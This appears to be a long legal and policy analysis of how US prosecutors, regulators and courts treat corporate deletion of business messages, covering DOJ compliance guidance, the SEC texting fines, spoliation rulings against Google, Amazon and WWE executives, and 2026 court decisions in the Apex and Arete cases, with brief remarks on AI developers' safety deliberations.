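The "policy environment" questions are about the company's ability to access business messages, particularly on phones it does not own. Prosecutors ask what happens to the data when an employee replaces a phone, whether the company's rules allow it to review business messages on personal devices, what exceptions it has made, and which privacy, security and employment laws limit its access. A prosecutor would request the written policies, any consent forms that staff signed and the IT department's records of old phones. Some companies tell employees to copy business texts from their own phones into the company's system, and prosecutors ask whether people do it. If a company had 400 salespeople under such a rule and its archive showed only eleven transferred messages in a year, prosecutors could tell from the archive alone that the rule had failed.

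"Risk management" deals with enforcement. Prosecutors ask what happens to employees who refuse to hand over business messages, whether the company has ever used its right of access and whether it has disciplined anyone. They also ask whether messaging apps have impaired its internal investigations or its responses to prosecutors and regulators. The evidence would include disciplinary files, records of phones collected in earlier inquiries and a list of past requests the company could not fully answer. Most of the firms the SEC fined would have done badly on these questions because their supervisors ignored the firms' own bans.

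A company that has not enforced its messaging policy cannot create a record of past enforcement by rewriting the policy once an investigation begins. If the guidance changes behavior, it probably does so mainly at companies whose lawyers take its questions seriously before then.

### What the guidance can do to a company

None of this guidance requires a company to keep messages, and prosecutors cannot charge a company merely for giving poor answers to the questions in the Evaluation. The Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution Of Business Organizations*, the part of its manual on charging companies, describes itself as internal guidance that creates no enforceable rights, so a company cannot demand leniency in court because it has an excellent archive.

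The guidance matters because federal law makes it easy to hold a company criminally liable. A company is liable for a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. It can be liable even if its policy forbade the act. One sales manager's bribe can therefore be enough, so what happens to the company depends heavily on prosecutors' discretion. Prosecutors weigh eleven listed factors, including the seriousness of the crime, the company's cooperation, its remedial work and the quality of its compliance program. In most cases, no single factor is decisive.

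The answers on messaging can affect the charging decision, the fine and whether prosecutors impose a monitor, an outside specialist who checks the company's compliance and reports on it. Prosecutors can decline the case, seek a guilty plea or sign a non-prosecution agreement, in which the company accepts conditions and they file no charges. Under the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines, a court setting the fine considers whether the company had an effective compliance program at the time of the crime. When deciding whether to impose a monitor, prosecutors look at whether the company has improved its program and tested the improvements.

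A company that had weak controls at the time of the crime can still benefit from repairing them, because prosecutors also judge its compliance program when they decide whether to charge it. Repairs also count under the remediation rules in the May 2025 version of the Department of Justice's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*. The policy lists features that an effective compliance program "may include", such as independent compliance staff, but a company must appropriately retain its business records and put suitable controls on messaging apps, including ephemeral ones, to count as having remediated.

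The guidance applies when a crime is suspected, so a company whose staff have broken no criminal law may never have to answer these questions. This greatly limits the guidance as a way to make AI developers keep their safety deliberations, because a careless decision to release a model is not necessarily a crime.

### The same bribe at two companies

Suppose two manufacturers, Alder and Birch, sell water pumps abroad. At each company, a sales manager bribes an official to win a contract that earns the company $10 million in profit. Each company discovers the bribe in its accounts and reports it promptly, before the Justice Department knows about it. Neither case has aggravating circumstances, such as an earlier conviction for something similar, and the sentencing guidelines give a fine range of $20 million to $40 million in each.

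The department's current policy, in force since March 2026, has three tiers of outcomes. The table shows how they apply to these figures, based on the summary on the Department of Justice's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies* page and the account in National Law Review's *Department of Justice Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Criminal Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure* (2026).

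| Tier | Which companies qualify | Outcome | Fine in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part I | Those that report themselves, cooperate fully and remediate, with no aggravating circumstances | No prosecution, but the company gives up its profit and compensates victims | None |
| Part II | Those that cooperate fully and remediate, but whose report fell short of the rules or whose case has aggravating circumstances | Usually a non-prosecution agreement of under three years, with no monitor | $5 million to $10 million |
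| Part III | The rest | Prosecutors decide, and may impose a monitor | At least $10 million |

Alder archives its employees' WhatsApp messages. Its lawyers read the sales manager's conversations and find that a regional director approved the bribe and that two colleagues under suspicion knew nothing about it. Alder gives the messages to prosecutors, fires the manager and the director, and tightens its controls on payments. It qualifies for Part I, gives up the $10 million and pays no fine.

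Birch let its sales staff use Signal with messages set to disappear after one day, and kept no copies. It can show prosecutors the payment, but not who approved it. If nobody at Birch had reason to expect an investigation when the messages disappeared, Birch broke no general law by losing them. The loss also doesn't automatically rule out full cooperation, because a company has to disclose only the relevant facts "known to it". If Birch now archives its business messages, disciplines the people responsible and satisfies prosecutors on everything else, it can get the same result as Alder.

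If Birch's managers instead refuse to give up their timers, prosecutors could find that Birch has not remediated, which would put it in Part III. The fine would then be at least $10 million, because the Part III discount cannot exceed half. Birch could also have to pay for a monitor.

The lost messages could still hurt Birch in less direct ways. It has to analyze the causes of the crime and discipline those involved, which is difficult when it cannot tell who they were. Prosecutors also grade cooperation partly by its quantity and quality, and Birch has less to give.

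On the other hand, prosecutors have to consider whether they have enough evidence to win at trial, and the missing messages may have been the best evidence against Birch's director. If the manager had hidden the payment better, perhaps nobody would have found it. The policy makes deletion less attractive to a company that expects to be caught, but it has much less effect on one that expects all trace of the crime to vanish with its messages.

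### Demands that name disappearing messages

Birch's staff face a different kind of trouble if they keep their message timers running after a grand jury subpoena arrives. On January 26, 2024, the department's Antitrust Division and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce competition law, said they were rewriting their standard demands for evidence to cover disappearing messages explicitly. By then, the two agencies had accused Google and Amazon of letting relevant chats disappear.

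The change applied to letters telling companies to preserve evidence, grand jury subpoenas and second requests (the long document demands the agencies send when reviewing a merger). JD Supra's *FTC and DOJ Update Preservation Obligation Guidance* reports that the revised model second request names "Messaging Applications" and "Collaborative Work Environments". The agencies gave Slack, Microsoft Teams and Signal as examples of tools that can destroy messages immediately and permanently.

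The Justice Department and the FTC presented the new wording as a clarification of a longstanding duty. Manish Kumar of the Antitrust Division said in the department's *Justice Department and the FTC Update Guidance that Reinforces Parties' Preservation Obligations* that companies and their lawyers could no longer "feign ignorance". He warned that failing to produce disappearing messages might lead to obstruction of justice charges. The new wording should make intent easier to prove, because an executive who leaves a deletion timer on after receiving a letter that mentions disappearing messages will struggle to claim that the company overlooked apps such as Signal.

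The request in the statement was much closer to a litigation hold than to the SEC's rule for brokers, so a company could still have lawfully deleted the most revealing messages a year earlier.

### The position in December 2026

The Criminal Division revised its compliance questions again in September 2024. The messaging passage in the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) is unchanged from 2023, and the main additions concern artificial intelligence. Prosecutors now ask how a company assesses AI's effect on its ability to obey criminal law, what standard of human decision-making it uses to judge an AI system, and how quickly it can detect and correct the system's bad decisions. These questions cover the risks of using AI in a company's business, not whether a developer keeps the discussions in which its staff decided that a model was safe. The ordinary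 messaging questions would still apply to a developer under criminal investigation. The 2024 version appears to still be in use.

On March 10, 2026, the Department of Justice released its first department-wide corporate enforcement policy. It replaced the separate policies of divisions and U.S. Attorneys' offices in all corporate criminal cases except antitrust, where the Antitrust Division keeps its own leniency program. The law firm A&O Shearman found the new policy markedly similar to the Criminal Division's policy of May 2025. The new policy keeps the expectations about messaging, which began in foreign-bribery cases and now apply to nearly every kind of corporate crime. A summary on LexBlog lists record retention and ephemeral messaging among the requirements for remediation.

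Later documents have left that framework in place. According to the department's page, updated July 21, 2026, all its offices that prosecute corporate crime work under the policy. MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations* reports that a memo told prosecutors in a newly created Fraud Division to follow the department's broader corporate policies too.

On December 3, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced separate guidance for judging compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use "super intelligence". That is the department's term for advanced AI, according to Compliance Week's *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect from SI compliance* (2026). The guidance explicitly covers AI developers, but like the general Evaluation, it is a tool for prosecutors judging a company.

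The effect of messaging on actual settlements is harder to establish. The department normally publishes its agreements with companies, and a head of the Criminal Division, in a Department of Justice post, directed readers to the section of each agreement that explains the prosecutors' reasons. But a discount on a fine reflects everything the company did, from translating documents to making witnesses available. Even when prosecutors praise a company in an agreement for saving its employees' messages, readers usually cannot tell how much that reduced the fine. The SEC's fines are much easier to trace to lost texts because failing to keep the texts was the offense in those cases.

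The guidance also matters less if companies think prosecution is unlikely. *Trump administration has dropped or reversed 205 corporate enforcement cases* (Jaeger, 2026) reports a count by Public Citizen, an advocacy group, that includes criminal investigations, lawsuits and settlements reached under the previous administration. The count combines very different kinds of case and is not specific to messaging, but a general counsel deciding whether to pay for an archive would presumably take notice of it.

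### Privacy, foreign law and encryption

Employees' privacy is one objection to all this. A personal phone holds family photographs, medical messages and perhaps complaints about the boss. In the United States, most private-sector employees also have a legal right to discuss pay and working conditions with one another, so an employer that searches phones too widely may create a new legal problem.

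The department has partly acknowledged that a company's access to messages can conflict with privacy and employment laws. It asks for access to business messages only "as appropriate", and it tells prosecutors to find out which of these laws limit a company's access. A company can reduce the conflict by issuing work phones or by putting business messages in a separate, archived app. Neither helps much if employees keep using their own phones, as they did at the banks.

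The department is less accommodating about foreign law. Some countries restrict the transfer of personal data, and some have blocking statutes, which forbid companies to give certain evidence to foreign authorities. The department tells prosecutors to ask why a company believes foreign law restricts it and how it has kept its compliance program effective regardless. Under the May 2025 policy, a company that withholds overseas documents has to prove that the restriction exists and suggest lawful alternatives. This burden is reasonable, since the company chose to operate in the country and can hire lawyers there. But the two governments' demands may still conflict, and American prosecutors cannot promise that a foreign regulator will not fine the company.

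There are also good security reasons to use an app like Signal. Its encryption prevents outsiders from reading messages in transit, and its timer limits what a thief can find on a stolen phone. The encryption is fairly easy to reconcile with the guidance, because a company can capture a copy of each message on the employee's device and store it securely. The timer is harder to reconcile, because the archive keeps the old messages that the timer was meant to delete, and hackers may attack the archive instead of the phones.

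Justice Department prosecutors consider a company's rationale for each deletion setting, how it manages security and whether its approach is reasonable given its business needs. A defense contractor with spies in its network could presumably justify shorter retention for some messages than a furniture wholesaler could. But the guidance does not specify how much loss of evidence a given gain in security would justify, and the contractor would learn whether prosecutors agreed with its choice only after something had gone wrong.

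## What courts have done when companies outside finance deleted chats

For about 15 years, Google's chat system deleted employees' messages after 24 hours unless somebody chose to save them. No retention rule covered those chats, but like any company, Google had to preserve them once it reasonably expected a lawsuit or investigation. It kept deleting them after that point. Three federal judges considered the practice between 2023 and 2025. All criticized it, but only one gave the other side a remedy.

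### Google's 24-hour chats

Google introduced the 24-hour limit in 2008, according to the ABA Journal. An employee could save a chat by switching it to "history on". That year Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, sent staff a memo warning them not to put frank ideas in documents that opponents might use against the company. He also announced in the memo that Google would keep certain chats for less time, according to *Revisiting Litigation Alleging Google Discovery Violations* (Edelman, 2025). Government lawyers later called the memo an early sign that Google meant to deprive its opponents of evidence.

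The US Justice Department argued that Google was required to stop deleting chats from mid-2019, when the company began to expect the government's lawsuit over its search engine. Google left automatic deletion on for employees under the litigation hold and relied on each of them to turn history on for individual chats. The department said few if any did. Turning history on also did not save earlier messages in the conversation. The department also accused Google of falsely assuring it in November 2019 that the hold suspended automatic deletion.

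The daily deletions went on for nearly four years. The US Department of Justice (2023) told the court that Google ended them only just before the government moved for sanctions. It added that employees routinely took sensitive conversations "off the record", meaning into chats with history off. If so, the lost chats were probably more revealing than the surviving e-mails.

### What the three judges did

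Epic Games, the maker of the video game *Fortnite*, sued Google in August 2020 over its control of app sales on Android phones. Judge James Donato held a hearing on the missing chats in January 2023. Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google* quotes Google's defense that it had taken reasonable steps and that the plaintiffs had shown no harm. The plaintiffs already had many contracts, e-mails and strategy documents, and Google said they had not explained why the chats would contain anything unique. Donato found that Google had intentionally failed to preserve the chats and that this had harmed the plaintiffs' case. He ordered Google to pay their legal costs for raising the issue.

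The finding of intent allowed Donato to impose the most severe penalties in Rule 37(e). He chose the mildest of them, a permissive adverse inference, which lets jurors assume that the lost messages would have hurt Google but does not require them to. He called this a proportionate remedy in the *Pretrial Order for Epic and Match Trial* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023). He let Epic question witnesses about their chat habits but barred it from mentioning the inference in its opening statement.

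The pretrial order listed eight subjects that the jury instruction might name, including Google's relationship with Apple. The two-sentence instruction in the court's *Final Jury Instructions for Epic Trial* (2023) names none of them. The court told jurors that they had seen evidence that chats were deleted to keep them out of litigation, and that they could infer that the deleted chats were unfavorable to Google.

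Donato's own language was much stronger. On December 1, 2023, he called Google's conduct a "frontal assault on the administration of justice", as Albarazi (2023) reported in *Judge Slams Google's 'Deeply Troubling' Tactics As Trial Ends*. The jury found unanimously for Epic later that month, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in July 2025. No one can say how much the two sentences contributed. The jurors heard 45 witnesses and the court admitted more than 300 documents, according to Donato's *Order re Google's Renewed Motion for Judgment as Matter of Law* (2024).

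On August 5, 2024, Judge Amit Mehta, who heard the government's search case without a jury, found that Google had broken antitrust law. He declined to punish Google for deleting chats because the requested sanctions did "not move the needle" on liability. Mehta wrote that he was surprised by how far Google would go "to avoid creating a paper trail". He warned that a company that relies on its employees to save evidence does so "at its own peril", and that Google "may not be so lucky in the next one", the Deccan Herald (2024) reported.

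The next case was the government's suit over advertising technology, the software that sells and places ads on websites. On April 17, 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolized two markets. She wrote that its "systemic disregard of the evidentiary rules regarding spoliation of evidence" might well deserve sanctions, according to California Insider's *Google Violated Antitrust Law With Ad Tech Business, Court Rules*, but she saw no need to impose any at that stage. IPWatchdog's *In Latest Antitrust Blow for Google, Judge Finds Search Giant Monopolizes Certain* (2025) reported her adding that this did not mean she condoned the loss of the chats.

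Mehta and Brinkema had a sensible reason not to draw an adverse inference. Such an inference fills a gap in the evidence, and the government had proved its main claims without one. But this approach makes the penalty for deletion depend on how much other evidence survives, so a company that deletes its chats and loses anyway may face no extra penalty for the deletion.

The deletions may also have helped Google. Above the Law (2024) quotes Mehta as saying that, given Google's habits, it was "no wonder" the case lacked openly anticompetitive messages. Brinkema dismissed a claim against Google about a third market, and an outsider can't tell whether the missing chats would have supported it.

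Private plaintiffs suing Google in New York over its advertising business have tried to use the judges' criticism in their own case. In May 2025 they asked for permission to seek an adverse inference. According to Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation*, they argued that the earlier judges declined to draw one only because they had already found Google liable.

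### Amazon's Signal messages

In 2023 the FTC and a group of states sued Amazon over rules that allegedly kept prices high across online stores. Amazon had known since 2019 that the FTC was investigating. The FTC alleges that between April 2019 and May 2022 Jeff Bezos, Andy Jassy and other senior executives discussed business on Signal with disappearing messages turned on (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon's Bezos, Jassy Deleted Chats Despite FTC Antitrust Probe*, 2024). The executives allegedly included David Zapolsky, Amazon's top lawyer.

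The FTC said in filings quoted in Global Relay's *FTC accuses Amazon execs of using Signal to auto-delete messages, destroy evidence* that some disappearing-message timers were as short as ten seconds. It also said that Amazon waited more than fifteen months after learning of the investigation before telling employees to preserve Signal messages. The FTC knew the timer lengths because Signal leaves a notice in a conversation whenever somebody turns the timer on or off or changes its length. The notices show when people set messages to disappear, but not what the messages contained.

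The FTC's *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Motion to Compel Documents Related to Spoliation* (2024) quotes Amazon's reply that there was "no evidence" that its staff had used Signal to discuss the practices at issue. That claim is hard to rebut when the messages that would settle it are gone. Amazon also had better arguments. It said it had given the FTC 1.7 million documents and had invited FTC staff to its lawyers' offices to read every Signal conversation it had collected in which the timer had been on. In March 2026, it told the judge that Signal had never been a regular way of doing business at the company.

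In April 2024 the FTC asked to see Amazon's internal instructions about preserving messages. Law360 (2024) reported that the judge refused that July and told the agency to question an Amazon representative under oath first. In January 2026 the FTC and the states asked for sanctions. They also alleged that Amazon had for years deliberately deleted the unedited "raw" notes of business meetings, according to MLex's *US FTC, states move for spoliation sanctions in Amazon antitrust case* (2026).

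On April 29, 2026, Judge John Chun granted part of the FTC's request for spoliation sanctions against Amazon and denied the rest, according to MLex's *US FTC partially wins bid for spoliation sanctions against Amazon* (2026). He filed the order under seal, so the public doesn't know what the sanctions are. The trial is due to start in late March 2027, nearly eight years after the alleged Signal use began. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over delaying it further.

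Even a company that keeps its messages may be able to withhold them from an opponent by claiming attorney-client privilege, which protects requests for legal advice. Google trained employees to include in-house lawyers on sensitive communications, according to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, admitted marking e-mails as privileged only to show that they were confidential. In July 2026 a judge ordered Amazon to hand over several documents it had wrongly withheld and to review its privilege claims again, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission et al v. Amazon.com Inc*. Any rule that requires companies to keep sensitive discussions also has to address privilege claims.

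### Why sanctions are hard to predict

The duty to preserve begins late, so the most useful messages may be gone before it applies. The parties may also disagree about when it began. The company's opponent then has to show that the loss harmed it, or that the company intended to deprive it of the evidence.

Wrongful conduct alone may not be enough for a court to impose sanctions. Wisk Aero accused a rival aircraft maker, Archer Aviation, of stealing its secrets, and asked for sanctions because an Archer employee had allegedly deleted files. The judge called the employee's conduct wrongful but denied the request in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for Sanctions*. Wisk had not shown that the deletion harmed its case, or even that most of the material was lost.

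A plaintiff in federal court lost her whole case because she had deleted text messages and helped her witnesses delete theirs. According to Sidley, a forensic specialist compared the number of messages sent and received between their phones and concluded that they had coordinated the deletion. Intent can therefore be proved without a confession, but it helps to have both the sender's and the recipient's phones.

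State courts can apply different standards from federal courts. On May 26, 2026, a Delaware judge, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster, sanctioned Vince McMahon and other leaders of World Wrestling Entertainment (WWE) over lost Signal messages. Investors had accused McMahon of steering the company's sale to a friend's business, Endeavor. Laster found that the executives had been at least reckless, which would not be enough for the most severe federal penalties. The executives had changed their message deletion timers several times, often around important moments in the merger, according to Tosch Hoggatt, Goudiss and colleagues in *Court of Chancery Imposes Sanctions for Spoliation of Signal Messages*.

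Laster did not know what the messages said either. He presumed a short list of facts to be true, including that McMahon had chosen the buyer before WWE began its formal review of options. The defendants could rebut these only with "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". Weingarten suggests in *WWE Sanctions Ruling Pins Down Spoliation Lesson* that this may be the most carefully calibrated spoliation decision in recent memory. It seems fairer than Donato's vague instruction because the defendants know exactly what they have to disprove. But a judge needs enough surviving evidence to make a sensible guess about what is missing.

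### Compared with the finance rules

Under the finance rules, a missing record is itself a violation, so a broker-dealer's regulator does not have to guess what the record contained to show that the firm broke the law.

| | Ordinary preservation duty | Broker-dealer's duty under Rule 17a-4(b)(4) |
|---|---|---|
| When it begins | When the company reasonably expects a lawsuit or investigation | When the firm sends or receives the message |
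| What it covers | Material relevant to that dispute | Communications relating to the firm's "business as such" |
| What the other side must show | An avoidable loss that nobody can replace, plus harm or, for the severest federal penalties, intent | That the firm did not keep the message |
| Who enforces it | Usually the opponent in the lawsuit, through the judge | The SEC and FINRA |
| Likely result | Anything from no penalty to losing the case | A fine and a censure |

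JPMorgan paid $200 million although neither agency had to prove what its missing texts said or that anyone meant to hide them. Donato found that Google intentionally failed to keep its chats, yet none of the three judges fined Google for it. JPMorgan settled with agencies that can fine it for poor record-keeping, while Google was fighting antitrust lawsuits in which the chats were a side issue. Even so, the comparison suggests that a standing duty to keep records is much better at making deletion expensive.

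The standing duty also has drawbacks. Companies can be punished for losing harmless messages, and neither the punishment nor an adverse inference recovers what was lost. Enforcement depends on a regulator noticing that something is missing, which took luck in JPMorgan's case. An opponent in a lawsuit, by contrast, has a strong reason to look for gaps and can question employees under oath.

### Deleting everything before a dispute

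If no retention rule covers a company, it can set all its chats to disappear overnight and tell staff to hold sensitive discussions in them. When the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2005, it said that companies commonly adopt retention policies partly to keep information from others, including the government. It added that a manager ordinarily does nothing wrong by telling employees to follow a valid policy.

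A company has to be able to stop deleting chats once it expects a dispute. If it doesn't stop, an old memo praising the deletion policy for keeping evidence from opponents may help prove intent. Government lawyers used Walker's memo this way.

Suppose a company makes batteries for electric bicycles. In March, its engineers argue in a chat about whether two fires during testing should delay the launch, and their manager decides to go ahead. The chat disappears the next day. In September a customer's house burns down, and the company immediately stops all deletion. If the company had no reason in March to expect a lawsuit, it has done everything the preservation duty requires. The customer's lawyer can question the engineers under oath, but they will have to answer from memory because the messages that would show who objected and why the manager overruled them no longer exist.

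An AI developer can generally treat its safety deliberations the same way if no other law or agreement requires it to keep them. Even a developer facing several lawsuits has to preserve only what is relevant to them. A copyright claim over training data, for example, would not normally require it to save a chat about whether a new model is too dangerous to release.

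## Objections to the settlements and the court rulings of 2025 and 2026

Google and Amazon fought over their deleted messages in court, but almost every financial firm that the SEC and CFTC fined for off-channel messages settled. For four years, therefore, no judge had to decide whether the SEC was reading its retention rule correctly or treating firms fairly. Some of the sharpest objections came from the agencies' own commissioners. In 2026 two federal courts ruled on some of these objections and sided with the SEC on the main points, though by then its chairman was a critic of the whole enforcement campaign.

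### Whether a firm can comply

The SEC's commissioners approved the early rounds unanimously, according to Proskauer, a law firm. In mid-2024 the two Republican members, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, began to object to the penalties and undertakings in most of the cases. Uyeda called the fines "astonishing" given the lack of harm to investors, as Law360's *SEC's Uyeda Criticizes 'Astonishing' Texting Probe Fines* reported.

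On September 24, 2024, they dissented from the settlement with Qatalyst, an investment bank that had reported itself and paid no penalty. Qatalyst told its staff in 2008 not to use unapproved channels. In 2017 it gave them a way to text that kept copies of their messages, and in 2020 it required everyone to have a firm-issued device for business. According to Radical Compliance's *Another Take on Messaging Apps*, it also trained staff at least once a year, had them certify their compliance every year, and told them not to put personal phone numbers in their e-mail signatures. The SEC still found that Qatalyst had not monitored its staff well enough to ensure that its policies were "always being followed".

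Peirce and Uyeda objected to the word "always". They said the SEC was treating reasonable supervision as if it meant perfect supervision, and that firms did not appear to have "an achievable path to compliance". Morgan Lewis' *The SEC’s Recent Off-Channel Communications Settlements Create More Uncertainty* (2024) points out that the SEC never explained in the order what more Qatalyst should have done.

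This is a good argument against a charge of failing to supervise, which depends on whether the firm's supervision was reasonable. A judge might well have thought that Qatalyst's was. The argument is much weaker against the charge of not keeping the texts, because Rule 17a-4(b)(4) has no exception for a firm that tried hard to comply. In a firm of any size, somebody will eventually answer a client from an unapproved phone, and the firm will have broken the rule. Its main protection is then the regulator's restraint. The SEC showed some with Qatalyst, which paid nothing and did not have to hire a consultant.

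Qatalyst was also not quite as blameless as the dissent suggested. The SEC's enforcement director said that the messages involved senior leaders and continued after the JPMorgan case, although Radical Compliance blames "a few bad apples". Because Qatalyst settled, no court decided how much monitoring would have been enough.

Peirce made a broader complaint to a House committee on the same day, calling the campaign a "cash cow" for the SEC and saying that the typical case involved no fraud and no problem beyond the missing records, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Texting Crackdown a 'Cash Cow' for the SEC* (2024). The phrase is a little unfair, because the fines generally go to the Treasury and the SEC does not keep them. Peirce also told the committee that the record-keeping failures were "a serious problem", but she wanted the agency to work out better rules with the industry before fining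 anyone.

Paul Atkins, who became SEC chairman in April 2025, agreed with much of this. "That's not how a regulator should have acted," he said of the sweep, in a remark that Choe and Patrone quote. Atkins and Peirce have a reasonable case that the fines were too large and that the SEC's lawyers had more important work. But the absence of harm is not a legal defense, because a firm can violate section 17(a) without anyone losing money.

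### Apex Clearing and the milder terms

Firms also complained that the SEC treated similar cases differently without explaining why. The day before the Qatalyst settlement, the SEC let the fund adviser Atom Investors settle without admitting anything. Morgan Lewis found no other firm in the campaign that had been allowed to do so, and no reason in the order. In January 2025 the SEC gave a group of firms easier terms, and firms that had settled earlier asked for the same.

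One of them was Apex Clearing, a Texas broker-dealer. In its August 2024 settlement, the SEC ordered Apex to carry out a set of undertakings. That order disqualified Apex from FINRA membership and brought it under heightened supervision. The three broker-dealers in the January 2025 round also agreed to undertakings, but the SEC did not order them to comply, so they were not disqualified.

In their 2025 article *SEC Off-Channel Communications Settlements*, Robert Cook, FINRA's chief executive, and Greg Ruppert, who runs its supervision of member firms, counted 77 FINRA members that had settled on the harsher terms. They wrote that FINRA normally processed fewer than five membership applications a year from firms in this position.

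Sixteen firms, among them Apex, LPL and Raymond James, asked the SEC to bring the terms of their settlements into line with those of the January settlements. They wanted a one-time audit instead of a two-year process with a compliance consultant but did not ask for their fines back, according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Working to Modify Firms' SEC Texting Settlements* (2025).

On April 14, 2025, the SEC voted two to one against reopening the firms' settlements. The majority said that a firm must generally show "compelling or extraordinary circumstances" before the agency will reopen a settlement. It took this test from the rule that lets federal judges revise their own final judgments. Under that rule, a significant change in the facts or the law may be enough, but the majority did not count a later deal on better terms as such a change. It described the firms' complaint as "settlor's remorse"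 and said they had accepted the risk that others might get better terms.

The majority also rejected the idea that the firms were being punished for settling early. Even if the January firms did get a better deal, it said, that "would not be a basis for modifying" the earlier orders, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Denies Bid to Modify 16 Firms' Texting Fine Orders* (2025).

Peirce dissented. She accepted that the firms had not met the test the majority used, but thought another SEC rule allowed it to help them in the interests of justice. In 2016 the SEC had relaxed a settlement with the fund manager Millennium Partners without citing any legal standard. She called the January terms "demonstrably less draconian and costly" and said the SEC had never explained why firms that committed the same violation deserved different treatment. She would have made the undertakings voluntary for everyone.

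The SEC had only three commissioners that day, so Uyeda must have voted with the majority, though he had joined Peirce's dissent over Qatalyst. The two positions are compatible, because a commissioner can think a settlement was too harsh and still want firms to abide by the terms they signed.

In May 2025 FINRA offered the earlier firms part of the relief the SEC had refused. Cook and Ruppert wrote that FINRA could not cancel the firms' heightened supervision altogether, but planned to reduce the requirements to finishing the SEC's undertakings and sending FINRA proof. One reason they gave was fairness, since the two groups' violations were very similar. Another was that the SEC evidently did not think the January firms needed these measures. The earlier firms still had to pay for their consultants.

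In June 2025, the SEC, now chaired by Atkins, turned down more requests to change settlements, including one from Kroll Bond Rating Agency. The SEC replied that Kroll was a rating agency when it settled and had not claimed that its status or size had changed since, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Denies Requests to Modify More Texting Settlements* (2025).

Apex challenged the SEC's April refusal in the Fifth Circuit. At the March 2026 hearing, Judge Leslie Southwick remarked that modifying a settlement was "not an everyday occasion" (Bloomberg Law, *SEC, Apex Spar Over Off-Channel Communications Sweep Settlement*, 2026). The three judges ruled against Apex on August 25, 2026.

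Apex relied on the principle that an agency must treat like cases alike. The Fifth Circuit said that unequal treatment does not by itself make a decision unlawful. A company must show both that the agency treated it differently from others in a similar position and that the agency failed to explain why.

Apex compared itself with the January firms. The judges instead compared it with other firms that had asked the SEC to reopen a settlement, because Apex was challenging the SEC's refusal to reopen its settlement, not the settlement itself. That comparison gave Apex little support. The SEC's enforcement staff had not opposed the change in the Millennium case, where the requirements were becoming unworkable and had no end date. The staff did oppose the change Apex wanted, and Apex's undertakings were workable and temporary.

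The judges called the inequity in the settlement terms "undisputed" and said that the January firms were "lucky" to have been caught later. But an agency has discretion over the settlements it makes, and it cannot impose one on a company that refuses to sign. The judges wrote that even a harsh settlement with an agency's enemies requires their consent, and that Apex had given its consent.

The ruling seems right as a matter of law, though it is hard on Apex. If companies could reopen their settlements whenever a later one got a discount, the SEC could hardly ever offer better terms, and no settlement would be final. But the ruling leaves a company that has settled with almost no way to challenge unequal terms, however arbitrary the difference. The SEC says that, in its experience, the risk of a better deal later has not discouraged companies from settling. After Apex, though, a lawyer whose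 client is caught early in a sweep has a good reason to suggest waiting.

The ruling is also narrow. The opinion is unpublished, so it generally does not bind later panels of the same court. The judges did not decide whether the SEC had a good reason for changing its terms in January 2025, or whether it could have won the harsher terms against a broker that refused to settle. They also did not have to consider what "business as such" means, because Apex had already admitted its violations.

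### Arete and the meaning of "business as such"

That question came up in a case the SEC filed in Chicago on January 17, 2025, three days before the change of president. The defendants included the broker-dealer Arete Wealth Management, an affiliated investment adviser, several of their former representatives, and a former executive who had been both general counsel and chief compliance officer. The SEC accused the representatives of selling shares in Zona Energy, an oil and gas company that turned out to be a fraud, without disclosing how they were being paid. The investors they solicited lost nearly all the money they invested, according to the complaint (SEC, 2025).

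The representatives discussed these sales by text. The SEC charged the broker-dealer itself only with failing to keep its staff's business messages. Arete's lawyers soon asked the SEC to withdraw the case, citing the new president's order against the "weaponization" of government. The SEC instead amended its complaint in April 2025 and kept the charge.

Arete then asked the judge to dismiss the case on two constitutional grounds. The first was vagueness. A law can be void if an ordinary person cannot tell what it forbids, and Arete argued nobody could tell which messages related to a firm's "business as such". The second was fair notice, the principle that an agency may not punish people under a reading of its rules that they could not have known about. Arete said that no court had ever interpreted the phrase, that the SEC had given "no meaningful guidance" on it, and that the agency had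 used only "headline-grabbing" settlements to extend the rule to texts. It quoted Atkins, Peirce and Uyeda in support.

The judge rejected both arguments on February 27, 2026. According to Choe and Patrone, the judge found it hard to see what "as such" could mean other than "broker-dealer matters". The judge reproduced one of the text conversations in the opinion and noted that the messages covered soliciting customers, investments, approvals and fundraising, all of which the judge considered fundamental to a broker-dealer's business.

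Arete had also argued that when a whole industry breaks a rule, the rule must be unclear. The judge replied that misconduct does not become excusable "simply because it recurs". Peirce and Uyeda had themselves concluded in their Qatalyst dissent that the SEC should modernize its rules, and the judge wrote that the existing rules apply as written until it does.

The fair-notice argument was probably always weak. The SEC said in 1997 that a firm's duty to keep an electronic message depended on its content, and FINRA warned its members about texts in 2017. A broker who solicited investors by text in the following years had little reason to think those texts were not business messages.

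The vagueness objection is stronger for messages less clearly about business than Arete's. A defendant whose own conduct plainly falls under a rule usually cannot argue that the rule is unclear for others, and Arete's texts very plainly fell under this one. The judge therefore did not have to decide whether the rule covers a text like "Harlan meeting moved to three". The phrase "broker-dealer matters" may help firms a little, because it suggests that messages about the office lease or the holiday party are not covered. But a single trial judge's reading does not bind other courts, and this one came on a motion to dismiss, when the judge must assume that the SEC's allegations are true.

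The ruling is more worrying for individual brokers. In the main rounds of settlements, the SEC charged firms but not the people who sent the texts. In Arete it also charged representatives with aiding and abetting the firm's violation. To prove this, it must show that they knowingly or recklessly gave the firm substantial help in breaking the rule. The SEC alleges that the representatives knew Arete forbade texting and texted anyway to avoid the firm's review. The judge inferred from this that they knew the firm would not keep the messages, and let the charge proceed.

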